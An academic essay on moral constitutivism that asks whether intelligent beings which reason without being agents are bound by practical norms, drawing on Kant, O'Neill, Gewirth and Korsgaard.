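# Are intelligent beings that deliberate but are not agents bound by the norms of agency?

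## What constitutivism claims, and which beings put it in question

Practical norms are the requirements and reasons that bear on what someone should do. Constitutivism, a view in moral philosophy, holds that these norms have authority because they follow from what makes something an agent, or an event an action. Some constitutivists defend only modest norms this way, such as the hypothetical imperative, which requires a person to take the necessary means to her ends or give up the ends. Others think the same method yields morality itself, including Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which requires a person to act only on a maxim (roughly, a policy of action) that she can at the same time will as a universal law.

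If these norms get their authority from agency, they might not bind a being that knows a great deal and reasons well but lacks what makes something an agent. Perhaps no such being could exist, or perhaps anything that reasons well is an agent. If neither is true, a constitutivist has to explain whether the requirements of practical reason bind such a being, and what it would mean if they did not.

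### Agents, actions and deliberation

In its widest sense, "agent" covers anything that brings about a change, including acids and storms. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. On the conception that Schlosser describes as standard in *Agency*, his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent is a being that can act intentionally. This conception comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who tied acting intentionally to acting for a reason. Suppose you intentionally turn on a light and thereby unintentionally alert a burglar. Alerting him is still your action, because you did it by doing something on purpose. If you had alerted him by sneezing, you would not have acted.

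In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) gives a general description of agency that he expects all constitutivists to accept. On this description, agency is the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons as one sees them, and to take part in asking for and giving reasons. Particular theories then add a constitutive feature, meaning an aim, capacity, motive or principle without which a being is not an agent. This feature is the aim of understanding oneself for David Velleman, guidance by Kant's two imperatives for Christine Korsgaard, and the function of realising one's desires for Michael Smith. The same being may therefore count as an agent on one theory and not on another.

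To deliberate is to reason towards an answer. Deliberation is theoretical when the question is what is true, and practical when the question is what to do. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that practical deliberation is practical in two ways: it is about action, and it moves people to act. Normally the two go together, but a person can answer the practical question without acting on the answer, as when she reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that she should go back to work on her conference paper.

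Philosophers also disagree about where practical reasoning ends. On a narrow conception, it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, and forming the matching intention is not further reasoning. On broader conceptions, it ends in the intention, or even in the action. The dispute matters for any being that can form the belief but never the intention. On the narrow conception, such a being could do all the reasoning there is to do about action. However, Wallace and Kiesewetter think all sides should accept that practical reason, as a capacity, includes some power to change one's intentions.

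### Conditional and categorical norms

Anyone playing chess must not move a rook diagonally, since a person who does so is no longer playing chess. But the rules bind only people who have some reason to play. Someone with no interest in the game does nothing wrong by ignoring them, and the rules themselves give her no reason to start.

Unlike the rules of chess, moral norms such as honesty seem to bind even people who do not care about them. Philosophers call a norm categorical when its force does not depend on an agent's particular motives.

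In his entry on moral constitutivism for the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), Ferrero adds a second distinction, between a mere standard for grading and "robust" authority, which puts real pressure on someone to comply. What a knife is determines what counts as a good knife, so we can grade knives as knives. But the grade does not settle what anyone should do, and we may have conclusive reason to destroy a perfect knife if somebody is using it as a weapon. Ambitious constitutivists want to show that moral norms have authority that is both categorical and robust.

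### The two claims

According to Ferrero, constitutivists have to establish two claims. The first is that the norms of rationality and morality can be derived from the features that make something an agent. The second is that agency, unlike chess, is not optional. If both are true, one cannot set these norms aside by declining to take part.

The derivation is easiest to follow in the case of a game. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, sets it out with chess, and the argument has three steps:

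1. Every episode of chess-playing aims at checkmate, and having this aim is part of what makes it chess-playing. Checkmate is in this sense the constitutive aim of the activity.
2. If something aims at a goal, that goal is a standard of success for it and generates reasons for action. Katsafanas calls this principle Success.
3. So a player has a reason to make a move that brings checkmate nearer, and a reason not to make a move that puts it at risk.

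An obvious objection is that people sometimes play to lose, as a parent might against a child. Katsafanas replies that such a person is doing something more complex than playing chess, in which a further aim modifies or overrules the usual one. This reply is reasonable for games, but it creates a problem when applied to agency. If someone lacks the constitutive aim, the reply only changes how we describe her, and she may be content with the new description.

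To extend the argument from chess-playing to action in general, a constitutivist looks for an aim that every action shares. If there is one, every agent has the reasons that follow from it, whatever else she wants. Such an aim is hard to find because walking to the shop, robbing a bank and brushing one's teeth seem to have little in common. Constitutivists disagree about what the aim is, and about whether it is an aim rather than a principle or a function. According to *The Magic of Constitutivism* (Smith 2015), they share the conviction that some such derivation is possible.

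The second step also needs a defence. Success is a claim about reasons, so a constitutivist who simply assumes it has assumed part of what she set out to explain. Paakkunainen (2018) points out in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that a move may be good as a chess move without there being any genuine reason to make it. Suppose someone invents a game of stealing food from children, with standards for playing it well, and then finds that she cannot stop playing. The standards determine which thefts are good moves, but they do not seem to give her any reason to steal. Paakkunainen thinks constitutivists can in principle close this gap in the case of agency, but they still need to explain how a standard for exercising agency well becomes a reason to act.

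The claim that agency is not optional allows that some things are not agents and that agency can end. People fall asleep, lose consciousness and die, and Ferrero grants that there can be beings wholly indifferent to the standards of agency. As Walden (2018) formulates the constitutivist's point in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, it may be metaphysically possible for us not to be agents, but the question of how to live arises only from an agent's point of view. Not being an agent is therefore a practical impossibility for anyone asking that question. The argument does not apply to beings that never ask it.

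The two claims are also in tension. Walden reports a common accusation that constitutivists equivocate on the word "agency". When they argue that agency is inescapable, they mean something very general, such as acting for reasons of any kind. When they derive a substantive norm, they rely on a more demanding sort of agency, which a being might lack. A more demanding notion of agency yields more norms but lets more beings escape them. Whether the accusation is fair depends on the particular theory, as Walden says, but it explains why so much of the debate is about imaginary creatures, since the critic needs a being that has the general kind of agency without the demanding kind.

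### Four test cases

Four such beings will serve as tests. They differ in what they can do and in what they lack.

A *pure thinker* reasons about its beliefs, perhaps better than any human, but it cannot act on the world because its conclusions cannot move a limb or produce a sound. The best-known similar case is Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers (1994), beings that have a mental life but no capacity for behaviour.

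The *answering reasoner* works out answers to questions, including questions about what other people should do. If asked whether Anna should sell her house, it can weigh her reasons and reach the right verdict. It has no ends of its own, so it has no need to find means, and it does not care whether Anna takes its advice. Its reasoning is about practical matters, but it forms no intention to bring about what it recommends.

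By contrast, a *merely instrumental reasoner* has ends and pursues them with skill. It makes plans and corrects its mistakes about means. But it never asks whether the principles it acts on could be universal law, and it has no disposition to ask. It acts intentionally, so it is an agent in the standard sense.

David Enoch introduced the word *shmagent* in 2006 for a non-agent that is as similar as possible to an agent but lacks the constitutive feature from which constitutivists derive their norms. What a shmagent is like therefore depends on the constitutivist theory. If the feature is the aim of self-understanding, for example, a shmagent lacks that aim but is otherwise much like us. Enoch uses the shmagent to argue that the norms of agency have authority only over those who already have a reason to be agents.

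### Three questions about each case

We can ask whether such a being is possible, whether it is an agent, and whether a given norm binds it. A philosopher can answer these questions in different combinations, though people often conflate them.

A being may be impossible even if its description seems to make sense. Reasoning might itself be an intentional action, in which case nothing could reason without being an agent. Or having beliefs might require having desires, which would rule out the answering reasoner. An impossible being cannot be a counterexample, but constitutivists have to show that the being is impossible, and they cannot do so merely by redefining "reasoning" so that only agents can do it.

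If such a being is possible, whether it is an agent depends on the theory of agency. The merely instrumental reasoner is the clearest example. Paakkunainen cites James Dreier's view that agency consists in a disposition to deliberate by the rule that one take the acknowledged means to one's desired ends. The merely instrumental reasoner has that disposition, so for Dreier it is fully an agent. On Korsgaard's view, agents are also disposed to deliberate in accordance with the categorical imperative. She must conclude either that this being is not an agent or that it has this further disposition but exercises it badly. The being is at fault if it exercises the disposition badly, but it may not be at fault if it is not an agent.

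Deciding that a being is not an agent does not settle the third question. A moral realist, who thinks that moral facts are independent of the nature of agents, could accept that the pure thinker is not an agent and still think that some norms bind it. This is harder for a constitutivist, because she thinks the norms get their authority from agency. Ferrero is willing to accept that there could be weather-watchers, and also wantons, which are beings moved by their desires without caring which desires move them. He thinks both are indifferent to the standards of agency and that their existence does not threaten constitutivism.

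### What it is for a norm to bind

A norm binds a being when it applies to that being and has authority over it, so that the being is at fault when it fails to comply. A blunt knife falls short of an observer's standard for knives, but it is not at fault, because it had no obligation to be sharp.

Being bound by a norm is also different from meeting it. If only those who complied with the norms of agency were agents, there could be no bad actions, because anyone who did wrong would stop being an agent. The usual answer, which Ferrero sets out in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, is that something belongs to a kind by being subject to its standard, for instance by having the relevant aim or function, even if it fails to meet that standard. In chess, a player who blunders into checkmate has made a bad move, whereas a player who moves a rook diagonally has not made a chess move at all.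 A murderer should similarly count as an agent who acts badly. The difficulty is to explain why a merely instrumental reasoner, or a shmagent, should not count as one too.

If a norm does not bind a being, it does not follow that the being is permitted to do what the norm forbids, because a permission is a status within a system of norms. The rules of chess permit a player to castle in some positions and forbid it in others, but someone who shifts the king while dusting the board has made neither a legal nor an illegal move. Similarly, if the categorical imperative does not apply to an answering reasoner, then it neither permits nor forbids the reasoner to deceive people, just as it neither permits nor forbids an avalanche to bury a village. A person who has permission to do something can cite it in her defence, but a being outside the norm has no such permission to cite.

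The exemption also doesn't change what others may do about such a being. People it endangers still have all their reasons to stop it, just as they have reason to destroy the perfect knife. A being exempt from the norms of action may still be bound by other norms. Some philosophers are constitutivists about belief, who think the norms for believing follow from what a belief is. If they are right, a pure thinker that believes something against all its evidence is at fault in the full sense, even though it has never acted.

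## 1785 to 1793: Kant on rational beings without a moral will

Kant thought that morality holds for every rational being. Near the start of his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he writes that the command not to lie is valid for all rational beings and not only for humans, so its ground must lie in pure reason and not in human nature. If having reason is enough to count as a rational being, the moral law binds anything that can think. But Kant twice described a being that has reason and yet seems to lack something the moral law requires, first in the *Groundwork* and then in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793).

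Scholars cite Kant by the volume and page of the standard German edition, so 4:395 is page 395 of volume 4.

### A creature that only contemplates

The example at 4:395 belongs to an argument about what reason is for. Kant assumes that nature gives living things the instrument best suited to each purpose, and he asks what would follow if nature's purpose for us were happiness. He says reason would then have been a bad choice of instrument, because instinct would have achieved happiness more precisely and safely. A better arrangement would have left a creature's ends and means to instinct. If the creature had also received reason, it could have used it only to contemplate its fortunate constitution, rejoice in it and feel grateful to its cause. Nature would have kept its reason from "breaking out into practical use".

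Kant contrasts this creature with humans, whose reason does guide their conduct. He observes that people who devote their reason to enjoying life often end up less content than those who live closer to instinct. His argument requires that the description of the creature make sense, but not that such a creature exist.

The creature is close to the pure thinker. It has desires and its body moves, but its conclusions never guide what it does. Kant leaves it unclear whether the creature has a will. He begins the passage with "a being that has reason and a will", which fits us, and then describes how nature might have arranged things differently. Later, at 4:446, he defines the will as a kind of causality that living beings have insofar as they are rational. By that definition the creature has no will, because its reason causes none of its behaviour.

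In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) doubts that the creature is coherent. The creature admires how well its nature finds the means to happiness, and she argues that it could not do this without a grasp of practical reason. The objection shows that the creature needs the idea of a means to an end, but not obviously that it must ever choose a means for itself. Someone who doesn't build dams can see why a beaver's dam is well placed, and an answering reasoner with no ends of its own can see what would serve Anna's ends.

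### A being that only calculates

In the *Religion*, Kant distinguishes three predispositions in human nature. "Animality" covers the drives for self-preservation, reproduction and company, which do not require reason. "Humanity" is a kind of self-love that requires reason, because people judge how happy they are by comparing themselves with others. "Personality" is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient motive in itself. In a footnote at 6:26, Kant says that a being with the reason that humanity involves need not have personality.

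Kant writes there that even if a being has reason, it does not follow, as far as he can see, that the mere thought of its maxims as fit to be universal laws can move its will. The most rational being in the world might still need incentives from the objects of its desires. It could work out which of these objects add up to the greatest sum and how to obtain them without ever suspecting that there is a moral law. He adds that if we did not find this law within ourselves, no amount of subtle reasoning would produce it.

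This being reasons only instrumentally, though in a sophisticated way, since it compares possible satisfactions as well as choosing means. Kant grants that such reason is practical. In the main text he says that humanity rests on practical reason that serves other incentives, whereas personality rests on reason that is practical of itself.

Kant does not claim that such beings exist, and he thinks no human is one, because nobody can eradicate any of the three predispositions. According to the *Groundwork*, even the worst scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning, wishes he were honest and kind when he is shown examples of these qualities. In the *Religion*, a bad person is conscious of the moral law but puts other motives above it. The calculating being cannot do this, because it has no moral motive to put below the others.

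Kant does not directly say whether the moral law binds the calculating being. In the note, however, he says that only the moral law makes us aware that we are accountable for our actions, and he links personality to beings that are accountable as well as rational. This suggests that the calculating being is not accountable, and so not bound. Such an exemption would not amount to permission. Kant says earlier in the book that command, prohibition and permission do not apply to an action that results merely from natural laws and has no relation to the moral law.

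Korsgaard thinks Kant was wrong to allow that such a being is possible. She argues that a desire for health does not by itself give someone a reason to exercise, and that the reason comes from willing to be healthy, which means setting oneself to bring it about. She derives both of Kant's imperatives from willing. She also takes the note as evidence that Kant did not hold the constitutivist view she develops from his work. Her objection depends on that derivation, since it seems possible to will an end in her sense without caring about universal law.

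### From a free will to the moral law

Eight years before the *Religion*, in the third section of the *Groundwork*, Kant had offered an argument that seems to leave no room for the calculating being. It runs from 4:446 to 4:448 and has six steps:

1. The will is a kind of causality that living beings have insofar as they are rational. It is free, in a negative sense, if it can work without "alien causes" determining it.
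2. Every cause operates according to some law, so a free will cannot be lawless.
3. The law of a free will cannot come from outside it, because something alien would then determine the will. The will must be a law to itself, which Kant calls autonomy.
4. To be a law to itself, a will must act only on maxims that it can also will as universal laws. This is the categorical imperative.
5. A rational being with a will can act only under the idea of freedom, meaning that it has to regard itself as free when it acts.
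6. The laws that would bind a free being therefore bind this being too, whether or not anyone can prove that it is free.

Kant concludes from the first four steps that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same". He derives the moral law from what a free will is, and later constitutivists follow this pattern.

O'Neill (1989), in *Reason and autonomy in Grundlegung III*, explains why a person's own desires count as alien. They come and go, vary from person to person and have natural causes, so a principle that depends on them has force only while they last. She also stresses that the early steps of the argument are conditional. If a being is rational only in an instrumental sense, its rationality does not imply that it is free, and Kant's idea of autonomy is irrelevant to it.

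Korsgaard reconstructs the fourth step, which needs the most explanation, from an earlier passage in the *Groundwork*. If we ought to make promises sincerely only because God commands it, this law binds only those who must obey God. A law that binds unconditionally cannot depend on a further law, and once we remove all such conditions, only its universal form is left to make a principle a law. One can still ask why a will that chooses its own law must choose one for everybody. Korsgaard concedes that Kant still had to prove that the principles we ought to treat as laws are the ones we would take to be laws for anyone in our circumstances.

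She illustrates the fifth step with a thought experiment in which you know that a device in your brain is programming your decisions today by working through your thoughts. You decide to work, realise the device must have caused this, and rebelliously decide to go shopping. Then you realise the device must have caused that too. Knowing about the device does not help you decide anything, so you have to ignore it and choose as if you were free.

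### Where "has reason" becomes "has a will"

At 4:447 Kant says that we must attribute freedom to all rational beings, but by the end of the paragraph he is speaking of rational beings "who are endowed with a will". At 4:448 he ascribes the idea of freedom to every rational being that has a will, and at 4:449 he explains that having a will includes being conscious of one's causality in regard to actions. His careful statements all require a will as well as reason, so they do not cover a being that has reason but no will.

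Between these statements, however, he gives an argument that starts from judgment in general. He says we cannot conceive of a being that reasons while knowingly letting something else direct its judgments, because it would then attribute those judgments to an impulse and not to its reason. If a woman realises that she believes a bridge is safe only because she is anxious to get home, she can no longer regard the belief as something she worked out. A reasoner must therefore regard itself as the author of its principles, and Kant concludes that, "as practical reason or as the will of a rational being", it must regard itself as free.

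The premise holds for a pure thinker, which cannot treat a judgment as reasoned if it believes an impulse produced it. But the conclusion concerns practical reason, which a pure thinker does not have, so the argument shows only that a pure thinker must regard itself as free in judging. The categorical imperative, as Kant uses it here, is a principle for choosing maxims of action, and a pure thinker has no such maxims to test. The argument would bring a pure thinker under the moral law only if judging were a kind of acting, which later philosophers dispute.

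The answering reasoner is in a similar position even though it thinks about action. It could follow every step of Kant's argument and judge correctly that Anna may act only on maxims she can will as universal laws. It would have to regard this judgment as its own, but the law would be a law for Anna's will.

The calculating being is the hardest case because its reason does affect its conduct. It may have to regard itself as the author of every principle it acts on, including the principle of seeking the greatest sum of satisfaction. If so, the argument at 4:448 leads it towards the moral law, and Kant's note of 1793 is mistaken. But it may only need to regard its calculations as its own while it takes its incentives from desire, in which case the argument does not apply to it.

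Kant gives some support to the second answer at 4:459, where he distinguishes the will from a mere faculty of desire and describes it as the capacity to determine oneself to action by laws of reason, independently of natural instincts. The calculating being may have no will in this sense. But this answer makes the argument much less useful against a clever egoist, who can agree that everyone with such a will is subject to morality and ask why she should think she has one.

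### The circle and the "fact of reason"

At 4:450 Kant admits a related problem, which is that his argument seems circular. We assume that we are free in order to think of ourselves as under moral laws, and then think of ourselves as under moral laws because we have assumed that we are free. He replies that we can regard ourselves from two standpoints. As objects of the senses, we belong to the natural world and are subject to its causal laws. But our reason forms ideas that go beyond anything the senses supply, so we must also count ourselves as members of a "world of understanding". From that standpoint, we must think of our will as free.

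The gap between reason and will reappears in this reply. At 4:452, the activity that places us in the world of understanding is distinguishing that world from the world of the senses. This is a theoretical activity, and a pure thinker could do it. Kant then says that a human being must think of "the causality of its own will" as free, but he has already taken the will for granted. Korsgaard raises a similar objection. Forming the idea of an uncaused cause is a task for theoretical reason, and she finds it hard to see how this could make us regard ourselves as free agents unless we already had a reason to think we were capable of free agency. Kant says at the end of the *Groundwork* that reason would overstep its limits if it tried to explain how pure reason can be practical.

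In the passages of the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that Korsgaard discusses, Kant says that a "deduction" of the moral law, meaning a justification of its authority over us, is neither necessary nor possible. He holds that we become conscious of the law as soon as we form maxims. He calls this consciousness a "fact of reason" and infers from it that we are free. This reverses the argument of the *Groundwork*, which went from freedom to morality.

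Kant thereby concedes that no proof of the moral law starts from reasoning in general. People who are already conscious of the law do not need such a proof, and the calculating being, which never suspects the law, could not get one. This does not settle whether the calculating being is exempt from the law or merely ignorant of it, since somebody can be subject to a law she has never heard of. According to Korsgaard, Kant also assumes that if a command has authority over us and we know that it does, it can motivate us. Suppose someone fully explained the moral law to the calculating being, and the law still could not motivate it. On Kant's assumption, the law would then have no authority that the being could recognise, and ignorance would no longer be a good explanation of its indifference.

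Commentators disagree about how far Kant retreated. On one familiar reading, he fell back on a dogmatic appeal to intuition because his earlier proof had failed. Korsgaard replies that he still had an argument for what the moral law requires, and that only its authority over us rests on the fact of reason. O'Neill suggests, more tentatively, that this fact may be something reasoners make rather than simply find, since Kant's word for "fact" comes from the Latin *factum*, which can mean something made. They would make it by disciplining their own thought and so constructing the authority of reason. She says that establishing this reading would take much more work on the texts.

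### O'Neill on thinking under the categorical imperative

In the preface to the *Groundwork* (4:391), Kant says that a complete critique of practical reason would have to show that practical and theoretical reason share a common principle, because they are ultimately one and the same reason. He does not attempt this in the book. O'Neill proposes that the common principle is the categorical imperative. If she is right, it governs thinking as well as acting, and a being does not need a will to be subject to it.

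O'Neill begins by asking why anyone should accept the principles of reasoning. If we defend a principle by appealing to a church, a state, an expert or our own preferences, it has authority only for those who accept that source. Nor can we step outside all our thinking to find a foundation for it. But we can discipline our thinking by principles that survive criticism from anyone. O'Neill draws here on the *Critique of Pure Reason*, in which Kant compares the verdict of reason to an agreement among free citizens who may each raise objections. Someone who wants to reason must therefore reject principles that people with different characters and circumstances could not also follow. O'Neill identifies this requirement with the categorical imperative. She finds the same test in Kant's essay on orientation in thinking, where he says that to use one's own reason is to ask whether the ground of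 an assumption could be a universal principle for using reason.

On this reading, the principle binds a pure thinker. Suppose it accepts a theory of the tides only because its favourite predecessor proposed it. Thinkers with other favourites could not follow the principle "Believe whatever my favourite says". The pure thinker is at fault, not just short of an observer's standard, because the requirement comes from the self-discipline that makes its thinking reasoning. O'Neill expects finite beings to fail in this way sometimes, which is why reason takes the form of an imperative for them.

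The pure thinker is bound by very little that we would recognise as morality. It cannot lie, because it cannot assert anything, and it cannot break a promise or refuse to help anyone. It can be honest only in forming its own beliefs. An answering reasoner is bound by somewhat more. If it concludes that Anna should sell her house, it must have grounds that reasoners without its prejudices could accept. O'Neill extends the categorical imperative to thinkers by stating it more generally, but the general principle yields duties towards others only when applied to maxims of action.

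O'Neill also argues that we could not have knowledge of nature without being agents. If she is right, many pure thinkers would be impossible. She relies on two examples from the *Critique of Pure Reason*. We can view the parts of a house in various orders, but when we watch a ship moving, the order of our perceptions is not up to us. According to O'Neill, we can recognise the second kind of sequence as objective only by contrast with sequences that we control. A being that controlled nothing could not distinguish real events from fantasy, so it could not discover causes.

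This argument shows less than O'Neill needs if the aim is to reach morality. Even a bird can control where it looks, and this ability does not seem to involve governing one's conduct by principles, still less by universal ones. The argument also does not apply to a thinker that does only mathematics and makes no claims about nature. O'Neill herself regards the result as conditional. She thinks it gives people who accept scientific knowledge a strong reason to accept the practical standpoint too, but is not a proof for everyone.

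The calculating being is a difficult case for O'Neill. She holds that to let desires settle one's principles is to defer to an alien authority, so this being's reasoning is at best incomplete. It is more plausible to say that the being reasons, and is therefore subject to a principle it neglects, than to say that it does not really reason. Denying that it reasons looks like a redefinition, since Kant thought the most rational being in the world might be like this. But the more plausible view requires the further claim that anyone who reasons at all must test all of her principles, including those that fix her ends. Without that claim, the being could test its beliefs about means with perfect discipline, never ask whether its ends were worth pursuing, and neglect nothing that reasoning requires.

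## 1978 to 2009: Gewirth and Korsgaard derive moral requirements from action

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose, whatever it is, must accept a moral principle or contradict herself. If he was right, even Kant's calculating being could discover a moral law by reasoning about its own position. Korsgaard also derives morality from action, but she starts from a richer idea of what an agent is.

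### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

Gewirth's argument is about *prospective purposive agents*, meaning beings that act, or can be expected to act, for purposes they want to fulfil. He thinks all action is voluntary, because the agent controls her behaviour by an unforced and informed choice, and purposive, because she aims at something she judges to be good. "Good" here means only "worth getting", by whatever standard she uses. A burglar thinks the silver is good in this sense, even if he knows that stealing is wrong.

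The argument is in the first person. It runs as follows, in a form close to the one in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*:

1. I do X for end E.
2. E is good.
3. I cannot expect to achieve E, or any other end, without freedom and well-being, so my freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
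6. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
7. I have these rights because I am a prospective purposive agent.
8. All prospective purposive agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

Freedom is control over one's behaviour, which violence, coercion and deception can take away. Well-being includes life, health and food. It also includes whatever preserves a person's ability to act, such as not being robbed, and whatever increases it, such as education. Gewirth concludes that we must act in accordance with these rights, both our own and those of everyone our actions affect. He calls this the Principle of Generic Consistency. It also requires us to help people who cannot secure these goods by themselves, if we can do so without a comparable loss to ourselves.

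In a summary that Toddington quotes, Gewirth says that every agent makes these judgments "implicitly", so people need not say them to themselves. Each step is a judgment that an agent has to accept from her own point of view, given the steps she has already accepted. Gewirth calls this the dialectically necessary method. He does not argue that agents have rights because they need things, which would be an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Strictly, his method shows that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights, which is weaker than showing that they have them.

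### From my claim to everyone's claim

The step from needing freedom to claiming a right to it is already open to doubt. A course handout from Pomona College (2021) sets out the defence of this step as a proof by contradiction. If I deny that I have the right, I accept that it is permissible for me to be without freedom and well-being, which conflicts with my judgment that I must have them.

But an agent can also decline to judge what others may do. If two shipwrecked sailors need the same lifejacket, a sailor who recognises no norms here can fight for it without thinking either that the other would do wrong to take it or that the other is permitted to take it. Gewirth's defenders deny that he confuses a "must" of need with a moral "ought", but they still have to explain why an agent who needs something must make a demand on others and not simply try to get it.

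The most disputed part of the argument is the move from what I must claim for myself to what others may claim from me. At step 6 the rights are prudential, since I claim them to protect my own interests, but by step 8 they are moral, because I have to respect them in other people. Gewirth justifies this change at step 7 by arguing that if being an agent is a sufficient reason for me to have the rights, it must be a sufficient reason for anyone to have them.

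One objection is that I might claim the rights for a narrower reason than being an agent. The handout replies that if I had them only because I am, say, American, I would have to accept that I could lack them, which I cannot do as an agent. *Reason and Morality: A Critique of Alan Gewirth's Argument for an Egalitarian Morality* rejects this kind of reply, arguing that Gewirth has not ruled out more restrictive conditions. An exceptionally gifted agent might claim her rights on the basis of her gifts, and she would then owe nothing to agents without them.

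Korsgaard makes a more basic objection in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Consistency can require me to admit that your desires are reasons for you, as mine are for me, but it cannot make your desires reasons for me. In chess, White must grant that Black has the same kind of reason to checkmate her as she has to checkmate him, but this gives her no reason to help him. If the claim at step 6 means only that my freedom matters to my projects, it generalises only to the claim that everyone's freedom matters to their own projects. Step 8 follows only if the claim at step 6 already means that my agency gives others a reason to leave me alone, and a purely prudential agent has not said that.

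In *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, Bauhn defends the step by arguing that a prudent agent has to identify with the role of a "generic agent", and not only with her particular purposes. Her reasons for claiming rights would then belong to the role, so anyone else in the role could claim those rights too. A sensible person looks after the abilities she would need for any project, but she can value them because they are hers, and it is unclear why prudence should forbid this.

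### Which deliberators Gewirth's argument reaches

Gewirth requires little of an agent, so his argument applies to almost any being that pursues ends. A being that reasons only about how to achieve its ends still chooses means and needs freedom and well-being to succeed. If every step of the argument is sound, such a being contradicts itself whenever it ignores the rights of others, even if it has never asked whether its principles could be universal law. It would then violate the standard of consistency that it already uses in planning.

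But if the step to moral rights fails, the merely instrumental reasoner can stop at step 6 without making a mistake. It will predict that other agents want to keep their freedom, and it will take precautions against them. Gewirth's theory is therefore useful against this kind of being only if he can answer Korsgaard's objection.

The answering reasoner cannot take the first step of the argument, because it does nothing for an end of its own. It can work through the argument on Anna's behalf and conclude that she must accept the Principle of Generic Consistency or contradict herself, but it does not have to accept the principle. Gewirth holds that an agent has whatever obligations reason justifies him in accepting, so it does not matter to an agent that the argument establishes only what agents must hold. This limit still matters for the answering reasoner, because it can consistently believe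 that all agents are committed to a false principle.

The principle also does not protect the answering reasoner, unless we can expect it to acquire purposes later. The same is true of a pure thinker, if thinking does not count as acting for a purpose.

### Korsgaard on action as self-constitution

Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* begins with reflection. An animal that wants to chase something chases it, but a person can notice that she has a desire and ask whether to act on it. Once she has asked, the strength of the desire doesn't settle the matter, and she needs a reason. Korsgaard thinks reasons come from a "practical identity", a description under which a person values herself, such as parent or doctor. A doctor tempted to gossip about a patient has a reason not to, because she could not do it and still think of herself as a good doctor.

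Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-constitution*, has a more ambitious version of this idea. She thinks that we make ourselves into agents by acting. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, explains the view with Korsgaard's example of a house. The function of a house is to give shelter, and its walls and roof must fit together to serve that function. Anyone who builds a house is subject to this standard, and nobody can sensibly ask why houses should keep out the rain. Similarly, on Korsgaard's view, the function of action is to constitute the agent as a unified whole, and the standards for action are the principles that make this unity possible.

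On this view, an agent is both *efficacious* and *autonomous*. She is efficacious if she brings about what she sets out to, and autonomous if she herself brings it about, rather than something at work in her. In *Constitutivism and the virtues*, Korsgaard (2019) derives the hypothetical imperative from efficacy and the categorical imperative from autonomy. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have another drink. If she decides to go home but never gets up, she is not efficacious. If a craving makes her drink without her choosing to, she is not autonomous, because the craving caused the drinking and she did not.

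Making oneself an agent may seem paradoxical, since one would already have to be an agent to do it. Korsgaard responds by comparing agents to living things, which maintain themselves by their own activity. An animal eats to go on being the animal that eats, and we do not think it must have existed before it was alive.

### The argument against particularistic willing

Korsgaard still has to explain why an autonomous agent must will universally. She does this by arguing against *particularistic willing*, which would be willing to act for a reason that applies to the present case and has no implications for any other. The argument can be set out in five steps:

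1. When I deliberate, I regard myself as something over and above my desires that chooses which of them to act on.
2. To choose in this way I need a principle of choice that I regard as my own.
3. If I willed particularistically, I would act on this desire now, and on another desire later, with no principle connecting the two.
4. Nothing would then distinguish me from the desire that happened to be moving me. There would be a series of impulses and no one who chose between them.
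5. So particularistic willing is not willing at all, and anyone who wills must will her maxim as a universal law.

If a man stays in bed because he is tired, and takes his tiredness to be a reason, he has to grant that it would also be a reason tomorrow unless something relevant were different. He may think tomorrow is different because he has a train to catch, but then he is relying on a more detailed principle. If he insists that nothing is different but that tiredness counts today and not tomorrow, it is hard to see how he is treating it as a reason.

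The argument is plausible when universality means no more than this, but then its conclusion requires very little. Even a person who always does what she most feels like doing has a principle, which is to treat the desire of the moment as a reason. Korsgaard accepts this, and says that a reflective person cannot be a wanton because even one who behaves like a wanton is committed to the wanton's principle.

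### From willing universally to the moral law

Because the requirement is so weak, Korsgaard distinguishes the categorical imperative from what she calls the moral law. The categorical imperative, as she uses the term, requires us to act on maxims we can will as laws. The moral law is more demanding, because it rules out any maxim that could not be part of a scheme of cooperation acceptable to every rational being. An egoist's law covers her whole life but nobody else's, so she can satisfy the categorical imperative and still break the moral law. Korsgaard needs further premises to show that the law must cover all rational beings, and that the reasons it yields are reasons for all of them.

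Kahn (2023), in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, illustrates one of her arguments, about the value of humanity, with a decision to eat a piece of chocolate. If I decide to eat it, I take eating it to be good. But the chocolate is good only conditionally, because I want it and having it will contribute to my happiness. My happiness is good only if I deserve it, which depends on my having a good will. Since a good will is just the capacity for rational choice at its best, Korsgaard concludes that I must regard this capacity as unconditionally good and therefore respect it in everyone who has it.

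The last inference resembles Gewirth's step from my rights to everyone's. Korsgaard concedes that consistency alone cannot support it, since I might regard my humanity as the source of reasons for me and yours as the source of reasons for you. So she also argues that reasons are public, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that no one could have a language that was in principle incommunicable. Suppose you are tormenting me and I ask how you would like it if someone did that to you. On her account, you realise that you would resent it and would think the other person had a reason to stop. You cannot hear my words as mere noise, so you have to recognise me as someone whose objection counts in the same way.

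Pauer-Studer does not think this is enough. I can make my reasons public by explaining them to you, and you can understand them perfectly, even though they concern only my interests. A buyer and a seller can understand each other's reasons for wanting a different price without either of them gaining a reason to give way. Korsgaard needs people to share reasons in the stronger sense of acknowledging their force, and understanding a language does not seem to guarantee that.

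The answering reasoner understands what Anna says about her reasons, takes them seriously and works out with her what she should do. It hears nothing as mere noise. But nothing is a reason for it to act, so Anna's reasons do not become reasons for it to act either. If such a reasoner is possible, a being can understand reasons in common with others without being under an obligation to them.

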